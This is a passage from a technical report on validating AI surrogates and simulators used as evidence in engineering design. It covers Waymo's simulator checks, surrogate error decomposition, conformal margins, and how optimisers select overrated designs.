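Waymo also used Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, as the basis for the model that generates the Simulator's camera and lidar data. Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, lets the Simulator produce events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. This reduces the Simulator's dependence on the fleet's own recordings, but it gives an assessor another model to trace. Gemini contributed to the foundation model, so the assessor should ask whether Gemini and Genie 3 were trained on the same videos. The Decoder noted that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

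Other developers may adopt a similar arrangement. NVIDIA suggests using its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for driving systems, as a critic that evaluates them and as a source of training data.

### Which of Waymo's checks could expose a shared error

Waymo describes several checks outside the Driver, and they differ in how much they share with it.

**The onboard validation layer** is a separate AI-based system that Waymo uses to check every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the World Decoder's outputs, and says the foundation model's list of detected objects makes onboard validation possible. If the layer relies on those outputs, it can catch a bad plan, such as a path that leads into a detected cyclist, but may miss a cyclist whom the foundation model has failed to detect. An assessor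 would need to trace the layer's inputs and training data, just as for the Driver.

**The Critic's review of real driving** doesn't depend on simulated cyclists, but the judgement still comes from a model with the same ancestor. Waymo also collects feedback from riders and local communities, and a complaint from a cyclist could reveal a dangerous pass that the Critic had rated as safe. Tests on closed courses could reveal it too, if someone thinks to stage a swerve.

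**Crash records** are the strongest of these checks, because a crash happens whether or not the Critic expected it. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares the crashes it reported to the US road-safety regulator with police-reported crashes of human drivers, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58).

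An outside study supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The Waymo figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

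These records are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads. But the records are available only after release. Waymo calls them "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to decide whether a version is ready.

Rare errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. If a shared error caused one serious crash per 100 million miles on average, the chance of seeing none in 271 million miles would be 7 percent. For a new software version with 10 million miles, it would be 90 percent.

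A low crash rate also does not show that the Simulator is accurate, since a good Driver can come out of a flawed simulator. Waymo could test the Simulator more directly by recording its predictions for each type of crash before a release and comparing them with what happens. The public data would allow a demanding comparison:

| Crashes with injuries | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
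| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Front-to-rear crashes depend heavily on how the driver behind reacts, which a learned traffic simulator has to predict. If the Simulator had forecast a much smaller improvement for these crashes than for those at intersections, that would be good evidence of its accuracy. If it had forecast equal improvements, the simulated drivers would be the first place to look for an error.

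### A tailgate and an airfoil

Two engineering studies from 2026 check their generated designs in different ways. In *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) redesigned a Hyundai tailgate to make it lighter and reduce how far it bends when twisted. They varied 13 dimensions, obtained conventional simulation results for 189 designs, and used the results to train surrogates for mass and maximum displacement.

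The surrogates guided a generative model during its training and while it produced designs. They also scored its designs and those of NSGA-II, a conventional evolutionary optimiser. The generator found better combinations of low mass and low displacement when each method could evaluate only 100 designs, but the optimiser did better beyond about 700 evaluations. Using the same surrogates for both methods makes the comparison fair, but either method could exploit the surrogates' errors, as the bracket's optimiser did.

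Lee and colleagues therefore rebuilt selected designs in the original design software and simulated them conventionally. The surrogate's displacement error averaged 5.8 percent on designs held back from training but was 20.5 percent for the lightest of three representative designs. That error was on the safe side because the surrogate had overestimated the displacement. The search had not included stress, and when the researchers checked it, they found that two designs near the light end of the range exceeded the allowable stress by less than 2 percent.

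This recheck removes the surrogates from the trace but keeps the solver, loads, joints and mesh settings that produced the training data. Six designs failed during simulation, which the team attributes largely to a mesh too coarse around highly curved areas. A finer mesh helped in trial runs, but the team kept the original settings for its data. A maker who wanted to use such results as evidence could rerun the lightest designs with a finer mesh and then twist a real tailgate.

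de Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability*, worked on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Their generator runs in both directions. Given a target *y*\* for lift, drag and pitching moment, it produces a shape *x*. Run backwards, it predicts the performance *ŷ*(*x*) of a given shape. Both directions use the same weights, so the study defines two separate measures:

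- self-consistency: ‖*ŷ*(*x*) − *y*\*‖², which uses the generator's own prediction
- round-trip error: ‖*y*(*x*) − *y*\*‖², where *y*(*x*) comes from a physical model, an experiment or an "independently validated forward surrogate"

Self-consistency can look good either because the shape meets the target or because the same error affects both directions. It is useful for discarding poor candidates. Only the round-trip error measures whether a shape meets its target, and only if *y*(*x*) is accurate.

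In the airfoil tests, *y*(*x*) came from three neural networks that differed in their random seeds, the numbers that set their starting weights. Comparing such networks can reveal errors due to chance in training, but not errors in the data. The typical errors (root mean square) were:

| | Lift | Drag | Pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the training average | 0.399 | 0.0334 | 0.0754 |
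| The generator's own prediction | 0.261 | 0.0193 | 0.0788 |
| The three separate networks | 0.107 | 0.0132 | 0.0451 |
| Generated shapes' distance from target, according to the separate networks | 0.125 | 0.0106 | 0.0318 |

The separate networks were clearly more accurate than the generator, whose predictions of pitching moment were no better than guessing the average. But for drag and pitching moment, the reported distance from the target is smaller than the networks' error, so the true distance could be larger than the value in the last row.

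The trace also leads to common sources. A single script calculated the lift and drag figures from simulated airflow, and nobody had validated those simulations against experiments or more accurate computations. de Campos and colleagues also designed combustors from measured data, which removes the flow solver as a common source, but they did not measure any of the generated combustors. They recommend a conventional computation or an experiment when a design failure could have severe consequences. The tailgate team carried out a stronger test than they did, although their definition of a separate check is stricter than anything in the tailgate study.

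### A dependency table for a wing

Suppose a maker of regional aircraft is designing a new wing. An optimiser changes the thickness of the lower skin and the position of its access holes, and surrogate D scores each layout. For the compliance report, surrogate E screens 4,000 load cases and picks 20 for the finite-element solver. The solver's stresses go into the report, and the maker then loads a complete wing in a test rig. Different teams trained D and E on different solver runs, so the maker regards them as independent. Tracing gives this result:

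| Component | Behind the design | Behind the evidence | Shared? | Error it could carry | Reference evaluation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate weights | D | E | No | | |
| Training runs | 6,000 runs | 2,000 other runs | No | | |
| Base model | A supplier's stress model, adapted to make D | The same model, adapted to make E | Yes | Flattens stress peaks at small holes, so E skips the worst load case | Solver runs on randomly chosen load cases |
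| Solver | Produced D's training runs | Produced E's training runs and the reported stresses | Yes | Treats riveted joints as rigid | Strain gauges at the joints of the test wing |
| Meshing script | Prepared D's runs | Prepared E's runs and the final 20 | Yes | Makes elements too large at the edges of holes | A finer mesh built by hand, or strain gauges beside the holes |
| Air-load model | Supplied the loads | Supplied the loads | Yes | Underestimates the load with flaps partly extended | Pressure measurements in flight |
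| Material data | Samples from one batch of metal | The same samples | Yes | The batch is stronger than average | Samples from other batches |
| AI set-up agent | Wrote the set-up for D's runs | Wrote the list of 4,000 load cases | Yes | Assumes there is always fuel in the wings, where its weight reduces upward bending | A list that an engineer writes from the regulations without seeing the agent's |

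The maker had compared only the first two rows. The rig test does not cover all the other rows, because its loads come from the air-load model, for a case E chose from the agent's list. If the model underestimates the load by 10 percent, the rig will pull the wing 10 percent too gently, and a wing that is too weak may pass. Pressure measurements on an early prototype could expose that error if the pilots fly with the flaps partly extended.

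## Checking a surrogate against the solver and against reality

In the wing example, even if surrogate E matched the solver almost perfectly, the compliance report could still contain the wrong stresses. A surrogate's prediction combines several errors, and most published accuracy figures measure only one of them.

### Three errors in one prediction

For the knee tray, the error had two parts: surrogate against solver, and solver against reality. The second part can be divided again. Let *ŝ* be the surrogate's stress for a shape, *s* the solver's stress on its usual mesh, *m* the exact solution of the solver's equations, and *r* the stress in a real part. Then

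*ŝ* − *r* = (*ŝ* − *s*) + (*s* − *m*) + (*m* − *r*)

The copying error, *ŝ* − *s*, is the difference between the surrogate and the solver. The numerical error, *s* − *m*, comes from elements that are too large or a calculation that stops too early. The modelling error, *m* − *r*, comes from wrong loads, wrong material data, or physics that the equations leave out. Engineers look for the numerical error in verification and for the modelling error in validation.

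A small copying error is not evidence of a small modelling error, because training compares *ŝ* only with *s*. If the solver's stresses are all 20 percent too low, a surrogate that comes within 1 percent of the solver will also be about 20 percent too low. A surrogate trained on a corrected solver could have the same 1 percent copying error.

*EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of design problems. Its definition of a design problem treats the simulated objective as only an approximation of the true one and includes a separate symbol for the simulation's assumptions and limitations.

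Engineers sometimes simplify the solver on purpose. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) replaced the front of the car with springs and masses so that a network could learn from a practical number of simulations. The average R² over 13 injury measures was 0.87, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. That figure measures how well the network reproduces the simplified car, so the team checks selected designs with detailed simulations.

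### The power module, error by error

Yeh's study of power modules measured all three errors for warpage. The module has a ceramic plate between two copper layers, mounted on a copper base. Yeh varied the thicknesses of the three layers and the type of ceramic, ran the solver on 60 designs, trained the surrogates on 48 and tested them on the other 12. Yeh then ran the solver on 13 designs that the optimisers had selected.

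| Error | Warpage | Stress in the ceramic |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error, on the 13 selected designs | 0.5% on average, at most 1.1% | 16% on average, up to 26% too low |
| Change on a finer mesh, on four designs | At most 0.03% | −15.9% to +15.1% |
| Solver against measurement, at three stages of manufacture | 18%, 34% and 15% | Not measured |

For warpage, the copying and numerical errors are tiny and the modelling error is large. The measured warpage was −376 micrometres after soldering, −195 after fitting the housing and +339 after moulding, while the solver gave −308, −129 and +287. Yeh attributes the gap to dimensions that the original experimenters had not published and to simplified models of how the solder creeps and the moulding compound cures.

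Comparing successive stages helps locate the error. The solver predicted the change from soldering to housing within 2 percent, so most of the 34 percent error at the housing stage carried over from the soldering stage.

Yeh also tried calibration, adjusting the creep rate and the housing frame to fit the first two stages. The best fit put both at the edge of their allowed ranges, and the error at the moulding stage, which Yeh had left out of the fit, rose from 17.5 to 25 percent. Yeh discarded the calibration. A maker who had used all three measurements for fitting could not have noticed the problem.

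The measurements cover only one module design. They show how far off the solver is for that design, but not whether it correctly predicts which of two designs will warp less, as an optimiser needs it to.

The stress result has a different weakness. Yeh averaged the stress over calculation points within 0.1 mm of the ceramic's surface, and the depth of those points depends on the mesh. Refining the mesh changed the stress by about 15 percent where it moved the deepest point and by about 2 percent elsewhere. Their depth also depends on the ceramic's thickness, so part of the apparent effect of thickness came from the sampling. A surrogate that matched the solver exactly would have reproduced this error. A better definition of the average reduced the problem, but the stress still changed by 7.5 to 10.3 percent on three of the four designs.

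### Where the optimisers ran into surrogate error

Most of the best trade-offs found by the two main optimisers lay near the edges of the design space, where the training data were sparsest. At least one thickness was within 1 percent of its limit in 82 percent of these trade-offs for one optimiser and 69 percent for the other. The surrogate underestimated stress by 13 to 17 percent in the optimisers' balanced designs and by 26 percent in the designs with the lowest predicted stress.

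The three largest stress errors in the test set had been a warning, as all were in designs with a thin ceramic between two thick copper layers. The database had only four such designs, and the split had put three in the test set and one in the training set. The drop in the stress surrogate's R², from 0.81 in cross-validation on the training designs to about 0.31 on the test designs, was another warning.

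Yeh added the 13 checked designs to the training data, retrained, and later added eight more. The surrogate's error on the compromise designs fell to between 1 and 3 percent, but it still underestimated the stress in the lowest-stress designs by about 10 percent. The mesh alone can change the computed stress by more than that, so Yeh could not tell how much of the remaining error came from the surrogate.

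### Fixing the domain and splitting the data

Before testing a surrogate, the maker should write down its domain of use, meaning the shapes, materials, loads and operating conditions for which the maker will rely on its predictions. A range for each dimension is useful but not enough. For example, Yeh's thin ceramic with thick copper was inside every range but had only one training design near it. The maker could also set a maximum distance from a new design to the nearest training design.

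Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, show what such a distance can and cannot do. They measure the distance between two car bodies by averaging how far each point on one surface is from the nearest point on the other. They then prove a bound that, in simplified notation, is

|*R*(new) − *R*(old)| ≤ *L* · *D* + *δ*

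*R* is the surrogate's expected error on a set of cars, *D* is the distance between the two sets of shapes, and *L* limits how fast the error can change with shape. The last term, *δ*, covers differences in physics and computation, such as air speed, turbulence model and mesh. Choosing similar shapes reduces *D* but not *δ*, so the domain must include the operating conditions as well as the geometry.

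The test data should match the planned use. If the surrogate will score new families of design, the maker should hold out whole families from training. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) did this with car bodies. Fastbacks have a roof that slopes to the tail, notchbacks have a separate boot, and estatebacks have a long roof. The error below is the size of the difference between predicted and simulated surface pressure, divided by the size of the simulated pressure. A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

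| Test of one surrogate, Transolver | Training designs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No notchbacks in training, tested on notchbacks | 5,374 | 0.17 |
| No estatebacks in training, tested on estatebacks | 5,388 | 0.24 |
| No fastbacks in training, tested on fastbacks | 2,231 | 0.49 |

The same kind of surrogate had an error of 0.15 on the ordinary test set. Most of the cars are fastbacks, so leaving them out also makes the training set much smaller. Elrefaie and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the smaller training set from the effect of the missing shape. Either way, someone who relied on the ordinary test figure would have expected less than a third of the actual error on fastbacks.

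*Mask-Morph Graph U-Net* (Li, Lehrer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of training a surrogate for crash parts, which are training on the target component alone, on all components, on all but the target, and on the others followed by fine-tuning on the target. A maker that plans to use a surrogate on a new component without more training needs the result from training on all but the target. For brackets, all variants of one base shape should go on the same side of the train-test split. The bracket benchmark described earlier, in which 98 percent of test shapes also appeared in the training set, would break this rule.

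### Measuring error where the pass limit applies

A surrogate's average error over a whole part can hide an error in the value that determines whether the part passes. Li and colleagues tested several surrogates on a U-shaped channel in an impact. Two of them had similar average errors in displacement, 2.3 and 2.2 mm, but their errors in maximum intrusion were 7.3 and 4.9 percent. The limit is usually on intrusion, which is how far the structure moves towards the occupants.

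Nerrise and colleagues found that starting one surrogate for sport utility vehicles from a pretrained model, instead of training it from scratch, lowered its errors in pressure and surface friction but nearly tripled its error in drag. A carmaker that had to meet a drag limit would therefore have chosen the worse version if it had compared the two by pressure error.

For a bracket with a stress limit of 320 MPa, the most useful figure is the false-pass rate, which is the fraction of surrogate-approved shapes that the solver fails. This rate depends mostly on shapes near the limit and on the direction of the error. If the surrogate predicts 300 MPa, an overestimate does no harm, but an underestimate of more than 20 MPa means the surrogate has passed a shape that the solver would fail. An average error of 3 percent over brackets that mostly carry 150 MPa is little help in estimating the false-pass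 rate.

A surrogate's error also depends on how its predictions are extended to the solver's finer mesh. The *CarBench* surrogates predict pressure at 10,000 points, while the solver's surface mesh has about 455,000. When Elrefaie and colleagues interpolated between the predicted points, the error of one of the best surrogates almost doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27. When they instead ran the surrogate repeatedly to cover every point, the error stayed at 0.14. A maker should therefore report accuracy for the same procedure that will produce the submitted figures.

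### Testing the boundary, checking the physics and freezing the version

Randomly chosen test cases rarely fall at the extremes of the domain, so the maker has to add cases there. In Yeh's problem, setting each of the three thicknesses to its lowest or highest value gives eight combinations. With four ceramics, that makes 32 solver runs, which would have taken less than a day on Yeh's workstation. It is also worth running a few cases just outside the domain to see whether the error grows gradually or abruptly there.

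Checking a surrogate's predictions for physical consistency takes little computation and needs no solver. The predicted forces at the base of a bracket should balance the load on its arm, and the air flowing into a region should equal the air flowing out. A prediction that breaks such a law must be wrong, but this check can miss other errors. For example, a surrogate could flatten the stress peak at a corner and raise the stress around it while still balancing the load exactly.

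After these tests the maker should freeze the surrogate, since the results apply only to the version tested. A file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals any later change. Yeh froze the solver model this way. When a seemingly minor correction changed some results by more than a preset limit of 0.5 percent, Yeh reran all 60 designs. The largest change was 9.5 percent, in the solder strain of one design.

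Fine-tuning is a much larger change. Nerrise and colleagues used ten simulations to fine-tune a surrogate for a new set of cars, and its pressure error on the original cars rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Replaying some of the original simulations during fine-tuning limited the rise to about 0.10.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A surrogate can also attach an uncertainty to each prediction, so that the maker knows when to run the solver. A Gaussian process does this by assuming that similar designs have similar stresses. A function *k*(*x*, *x′*), the kernel, states how closely the stresses in designs *x* and *x′* should be related. For a new design *x*, the variance of the prediction is

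*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *σ*ₙ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

where **k** holds the kernel values between *x* and the training designs, **K** holds those among the training designs, and *σ*ₙ² allows for noise. Once the kernel is fixed, this variance depends on where the training designs lie and not on the stresses found there. If stress rises much more steeply in thin corners than the kernel allows, the stated uncertainty will be too small. An optimiser will tend to go to exactly those corners when the surrogate also predicts low stress in them. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) warns that guarantees of this kind become vacuous when their assumptions about distributions are wrong.

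A simpler method is to train an ensemble of networks, usually with different random seeds like the three airfoil networks described earlier, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong, but errors in their shared data can make them all wrong in the same way. An optimiser that avoids disagreement will still accept shapes where the networks share the same error.

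### Conformal intervals and the designs an optimiser returns

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the surrogate and the distribution of its errors. An engineer takes 99 brackets that played no part in training, records how much the surrogate underestimates the solver's stress in each, and uses the 90th smallest value as a margin *q*. For the next bracket, the solver's stress will be at most the surrogate's prediction plus *q* with at least 90 percent probability. In general, with *n* brackets and an allowed miss rate *α*, the margin is the *k*th smallest value, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) rounded up.

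The argument holds only if the new bracket is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning it could equally well have been any one of them. The margin covers only the solver's answer, so the maker would have to calibrate on measured brackets to cover the stress in real parts.

An optimised bracket is not exchangeable with the others. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how bad this can be with a small example. A design has two dimensions, *u* and *v*, each between 0 and 1, and it is safe only if *u* + *v* ≤ 1. The surrogate ignores *u* and requires only *v* ≤ 1, so it underestimates the sum by *u*. If designs are random, a margin of 0.9 covers the surrogate's error for 90 percent of them, and the surrogate's rule becomes *v* ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that makes both dimensions as large as possible then returns *u* = 1 and *v* =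 0.1, which is unsafe because the sum is 1.1. With a margin of 0.99 the sum is 1.01, so this optimiser still returns an unsafe design every time it runs.

The effect also appears in more realistic problems. Thind and colleagues optimised a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network under many different cost functions. Without a margin, 49, 37 and 51 percent of the returned designs broke the true constraint. With a 90 percent conformal margin, the figures were 49, 35 and 49 percent, even though the margin covered about 90 percent of random designs. In further runs on the reactor and the plant, coverage of the returned designs fell as low as 17 percent. Random designs equally close to the limit had better coverage in almost every run, so the low coverage was due to how the optimiser selected designs and not just to their closeness to the limit.

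One possible repair is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the optimiser's choices. Thind and colleagues prove that this cannot work when the optimiser returns designs exactly on the surrogate's limit, because random designs land exactly there with probability zero. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) uses weights successfully with an optimiser whose choices are spread out, because it draws candidates at random while favouring high scores. In a synthetic test, ordinary conformal prediction covered 42 percent of the candidates instead of the intended 90. The weighted version covered 99 percent but certified only a sixth of the candidates. Someone judging such evidence needs to know which kind of optimiser the maker used.

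Thind and colleagues instead calibrate on designs that the optimiser returns. They run the optimiser on 300 new cost functions, check each design, and accept a margin for a 12 percent risk target only if at most 19 designs fail. None of the 22 accepted margins they retested had a failure rate above 5 percent. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 evaluations of the true constraint. At 2.9 hours each, with six running at once, these would take about 36 days on Yeh's workstation.

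### Physics-informed uncertainty

Violations of a physical law can also be used to measure uncertainty. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on frequency-selective surfaces, patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each pattern is a symmetrical grid of 18 by 18 pixels, which allows about 35 trillion designs. The team ran a solver on 10,000 random designs over two months and trained a network to predict the reflection *R* and transmission *T*, both complex numbers.

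For these surfaces, physics requires that 1 + Re(*R*) = Re(*T*) and Im(*R*) = Im(*T*). The team's uncertainty score is the total amount by which a prediction breaks the two equations:

*σ* = |Re(*T*) − Re(*R*) − 1| + |Im(*T*) − Im(*R*)|

On test designs, the rank correlation between this score and the actual error was between 0.53 and 0.75, about the same as for an ensemble of ten networks. The score needs only one network, but it misses wrong predictions that still satisfy the equations. If the true values are *R* = −0.5 and *T* = 0.5 and the network predicts −0.3 and 0.7, both predictions are off by 0.2, but the score is zero.

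The team then searched for designs with two target responses, band-stop (blocking a range of frequencies) and band-pass (letting a range through). It ran each method 100 times and counted a run as successful if the solver confirmed an average error below 0.1 from the target.

| What guided the search | Band-stop successes | Band-pass successes | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with all candidates drawn to the best so far | 10% | 0% | 35 |
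| Surrogate, with each candidate following its own best | 28% | 99% | 36 |
| Physics-informed uncertainty alone | 23% | 96% | 108 |
| Ensemble uncertainty alone | 24% | 99% | 390 |
| Physics-informed uncertainty with solver checks | 45% | 100% | 158 |
| Ensemble uncertainty with solver checks | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 |

The abstract reports a rise from less than 10 percent to over 50 percent. On the harder band-stop target, only the ensemble version exceeds 50 percent, though the two versions do not differ significantly. Adding only the uncertainty score did no better than using the surrogate alone. The improvement came when the team also ran the solver on one candidate in each round and used the results to steer the search. The team did not test solver checks without the uncertainty score, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

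A design team may find 45 percent success in a ninth of the time worthwhile. An authority considering the score as evidence can best use it to decide which predictions to recheck, since a prediction with a low score can still be wrong.

### Fluid and crash surrogates outside their training data

Changes to a car's roofline, front or mirrors can be enough to challenge a surrogate trained on earlier designs, according to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026). Nerrise and colleagues tested a larger change by applying five surrogates trained on DrivAerML, a public set of car simulations, to four other public sets without further training. Relative pressure errors rose from between 0.04 and 0.28 on the original cars to between 0.58 and 2.04 on the new sets. In 9 of the 20 combinations of surrogate and new set, the error was above 1, which is worse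 than predicting zero everywhere.

These figures may include disagreement between simulations as well as surrogate error, because the new sets also differ in solver, turbulence model, scale and flow conditions. Adapting the surrogates with ten new simulations greatly reduced the errors. But training from scratch on the same ten simulations gave a lower error in 23 of 40 comparisons, so a large pretrained model is not always the better choice for a new type of vehicle. Pretraining helped about as rarely on the sport utility vehicles as on two sets of simplified bodies, even though the sport utility vehicles were closer in shape to the original cars.

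Full-vehicle crash surrogates are newer, and *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) calls the field "nascent". It rates the solver's flexibility on unfamiliar cases as high because engineers can add new physics directly to the solver. *CarCrashNet* (2026) compares four surrogates on hidden simulations of two car models. Their typical position errors were 33 to 34 mm for one car and 22 to 23 mm for the other, with displacement errors of about 9 percent for both. Since the four networks have different designs but nearly equal errors, the data may limit their accuracy more than the network design does. However, similar averages do not show whether the networks fail in the same places.

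### What surrogates inherit from one public dataset

Every surrogate trained on a public dataset inherits the choices of the people who ran the simulations. Nerrise and colleagues list them for the two sets of road cars that many researchers use:

| Choice | DrivAerML | DrivAerNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Notchbacks | Fastbacks, notchbacks and estatebacks |
| Treatment of turbulence | Follows large eddies over time, then averages | Computes one steady flow |
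| Mesh | About 160 million cells | About 24 million cells |
| Air speed | 38.9 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Simulations | 500 | 8,000 |

*CarBench* ranks eleven surrogates on DrivAerNet++. If the dataset's steady-flow simulations misplace the point where air separates from the rear window, a surrogate scores better by reproducing the error. Close agreement among the best surrogates would then show only that they had all learned the same simulations well. The dataset also uses a single air speed, so the surrogates couldn't learn from it how pressure responds to a change in speed.

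Design tools also use this data. Elrefaie and colleagues mention TripOptimizer, which optimises car shapes on DrivAerNet++, and note that the dataset's cars all derive from eight base shapes. If a carmaker designs a car with such a tool and checks it with another surrogate trained on the same dataset, the two can share the steady-flow assumption, the mesh settings and the eight base shapes even if their networks are entirely different. A simulation that follows the eddies over time would test the steady-flow assumption, and a wind-tunnel measurement would test the simulations.

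## Testing a surrogate on the designs it selects

Engineers usually test a surrogate on designs picked at random, but a maker submits the *champion* for approval, which is the candidate with the best score in a pool of hundreds or thousands. Picking the best score favours candidates whose scores happen to be inflated by the surrogate's errors, so champions tend to be worse than their scores suggest. This *selection effect* occurs even when a surrogate's scores are right on average.

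*ShapeBench* includes NeuralFoil, an airfoil surrogate whose average drag error is as low as 0.37 percent when the air follows the surface smoothly. When optimisers used it to search for the highest ratio of lift to drag, its prediction differed from the solver's value by about 9 percent for the best design and by up to 18 percent for some others. Dividing lift by drag magnifies small errors, and the search had moved to the edge of the range where NeuralFoil is reliable. When designs had to work in several flight conditions at once, the error for the best ones was at most 2.67 percent, perhaps because an error then has to make a shape look better in every condition.

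### How large the selection effect is

Suppose a surrogate gives a design of true quality *t* a score *s* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is the surrogate's error. Assume that *t* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations *τ* and *σ*, and that *e* has mean zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*σ*² + *τ*²). When a score is above average, the expected share of the excess due to error is *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²).

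The champion's score is on average *m* spreads above the mean, where *m* is the expected largest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the excess by the share due to error gives

average overrating of the champion = *m* · *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

For 1,000 candidates, *m* is 3.24. If the error spread is 1 and the true spread *τ* is 3, the champion's score is about 10.2 above average, and a tenth of that, about 1.0, is error. If all the candidates are equally good, *τ* is zero and the champion's score is about 3.2 too high. If one unit is 10 MPa of safety margin in a bracket, these errors are about 10 and 32 MPa.

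The search is still worthwhile when the true spread is 3. The selected design's true quality is about 9.2 above the average candidate's, compared with about 9.7 for the best design in the pool. The maker therefore gets nearly the best design available, but the surrogate overstates its quality. An ordinary test on random candidates would not reveal the overstatement, because the surrogate's errors on them average zero and its R² is about 0.89.

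Late in an optimisation, the remaining candidates are often about equally good, which brings the maker closer to the 3.2 case. But nearly identical shapes have nearly identical errors, so a thousand variants of one bracket give the optimiser fewer than a thousand independent chances to find a favourable error. A maker also can't simply subtract 1.0 from the champion's score, because the formula assumes that errors have the same spread everywhere, and optimisers tend to move towards designs with larger errors, as they did with Yeh's thin ceramics.

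Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a more general limit. With *N* candidates, if the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with spread *σ*, the average overrating is at most *σ*√(2 ln(*N* + 1)), even if the errors are correlated. For 1,000 candidates and *σ* = 1, the limit is 3.7. It grows by only about 40 percent when the pool grows from 100 to 10,000 candidates.

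### How a rare error becomes common among champions

Some surrogates are accurate for nearly all candidates and badly wrong for a few. Suppose a surrogate seriously overrates 1 percent of brackets. A pool of 100 then has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them. If the error is large enough to lift these brackets above every correctly rated one, the top-rated bracket will be seriously overrated in 63 percent of pools.

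| Candidates in the pool | Average overrating, true spread 3 | Average overrating, all equally good | Seriously overrated champions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 | Nearly 100% |

The last column assumes a 1 percent rate among random candidates. If that rate is *p*, the rate among champions can be anything from zero to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The rate among champions is low when the overrated candidates are so poor that even their inflated scores don't get them selected. Testing random brackets measures *p* but does not show where in this range the rate among champions falls.

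A maker could still rely on random tests by making *p* extremely small. To guarantee that at most 1 percent of champions from pools of 100 are seriously overrated, it would have to show that *p* is at most about 0.01 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take tests of about 30,000 random brackets with no failures.

### Surrogates with equal accuracy and opposite results

Ma and Zhao show with a simple construction that a surrogate can fit almost perfectly and still pick the worst possible candidate. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. The surrogate scores them all correctly except for one candidate with a true value of 0, which it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, but it picks that worthless candidate. A surrogate that multiplies every true value by 100 has a very low R² but always picks the best candidate. Selection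 depends on the order of the scores, especially at the top.

Ma and Zhao tested how often this matters in practice on tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. The candidates were 1,152 settings for one machine-learning method, 576 settings for another, and 15,625 small neural-network designs, and each one's true value came from training the model and measuring its performance. They trained surrogates on a small share of the candidates, had them choose champions from pools of up to 1,000, and counted a failure when a surrogate overrated its champion by more than a fixed tolerance.

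Two of the surrogates were linear models made by the same procedure from the same kind of data. They overrated random candidates by more than the tolerance almost equally often, in 24.7 and 25.2 percent of cases. But with pools of 1,000 candidates, one surrogate's champions never failed and the other's failed every time.

Similar failures occurred on another task, for which Ma and Zhao trained ten linear surrogates in the same way. Each overrated 28 to 33 percent of random candidates. With large pools, the champions of four surrogates failed almost every time, those of five failed less than 1 percent of the time, and those of the remaining one failed 13 percent of the time. Other kinds of surrogate overrated as many as a third of random candidates but almost none of their champions. A surrogate's accuracy on random designs is therefore not a safe guide to how often its champions will fail,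 and neither is the good record of an earlier surrogate made the same way.

The bad linear surrogates usually predicted a higher value for the champion than any value in their training data. An assessor can check for this warning sign without running a solver. But it did not work for surrogates built from decision trees, so its absence does not show that a surrogate is good.

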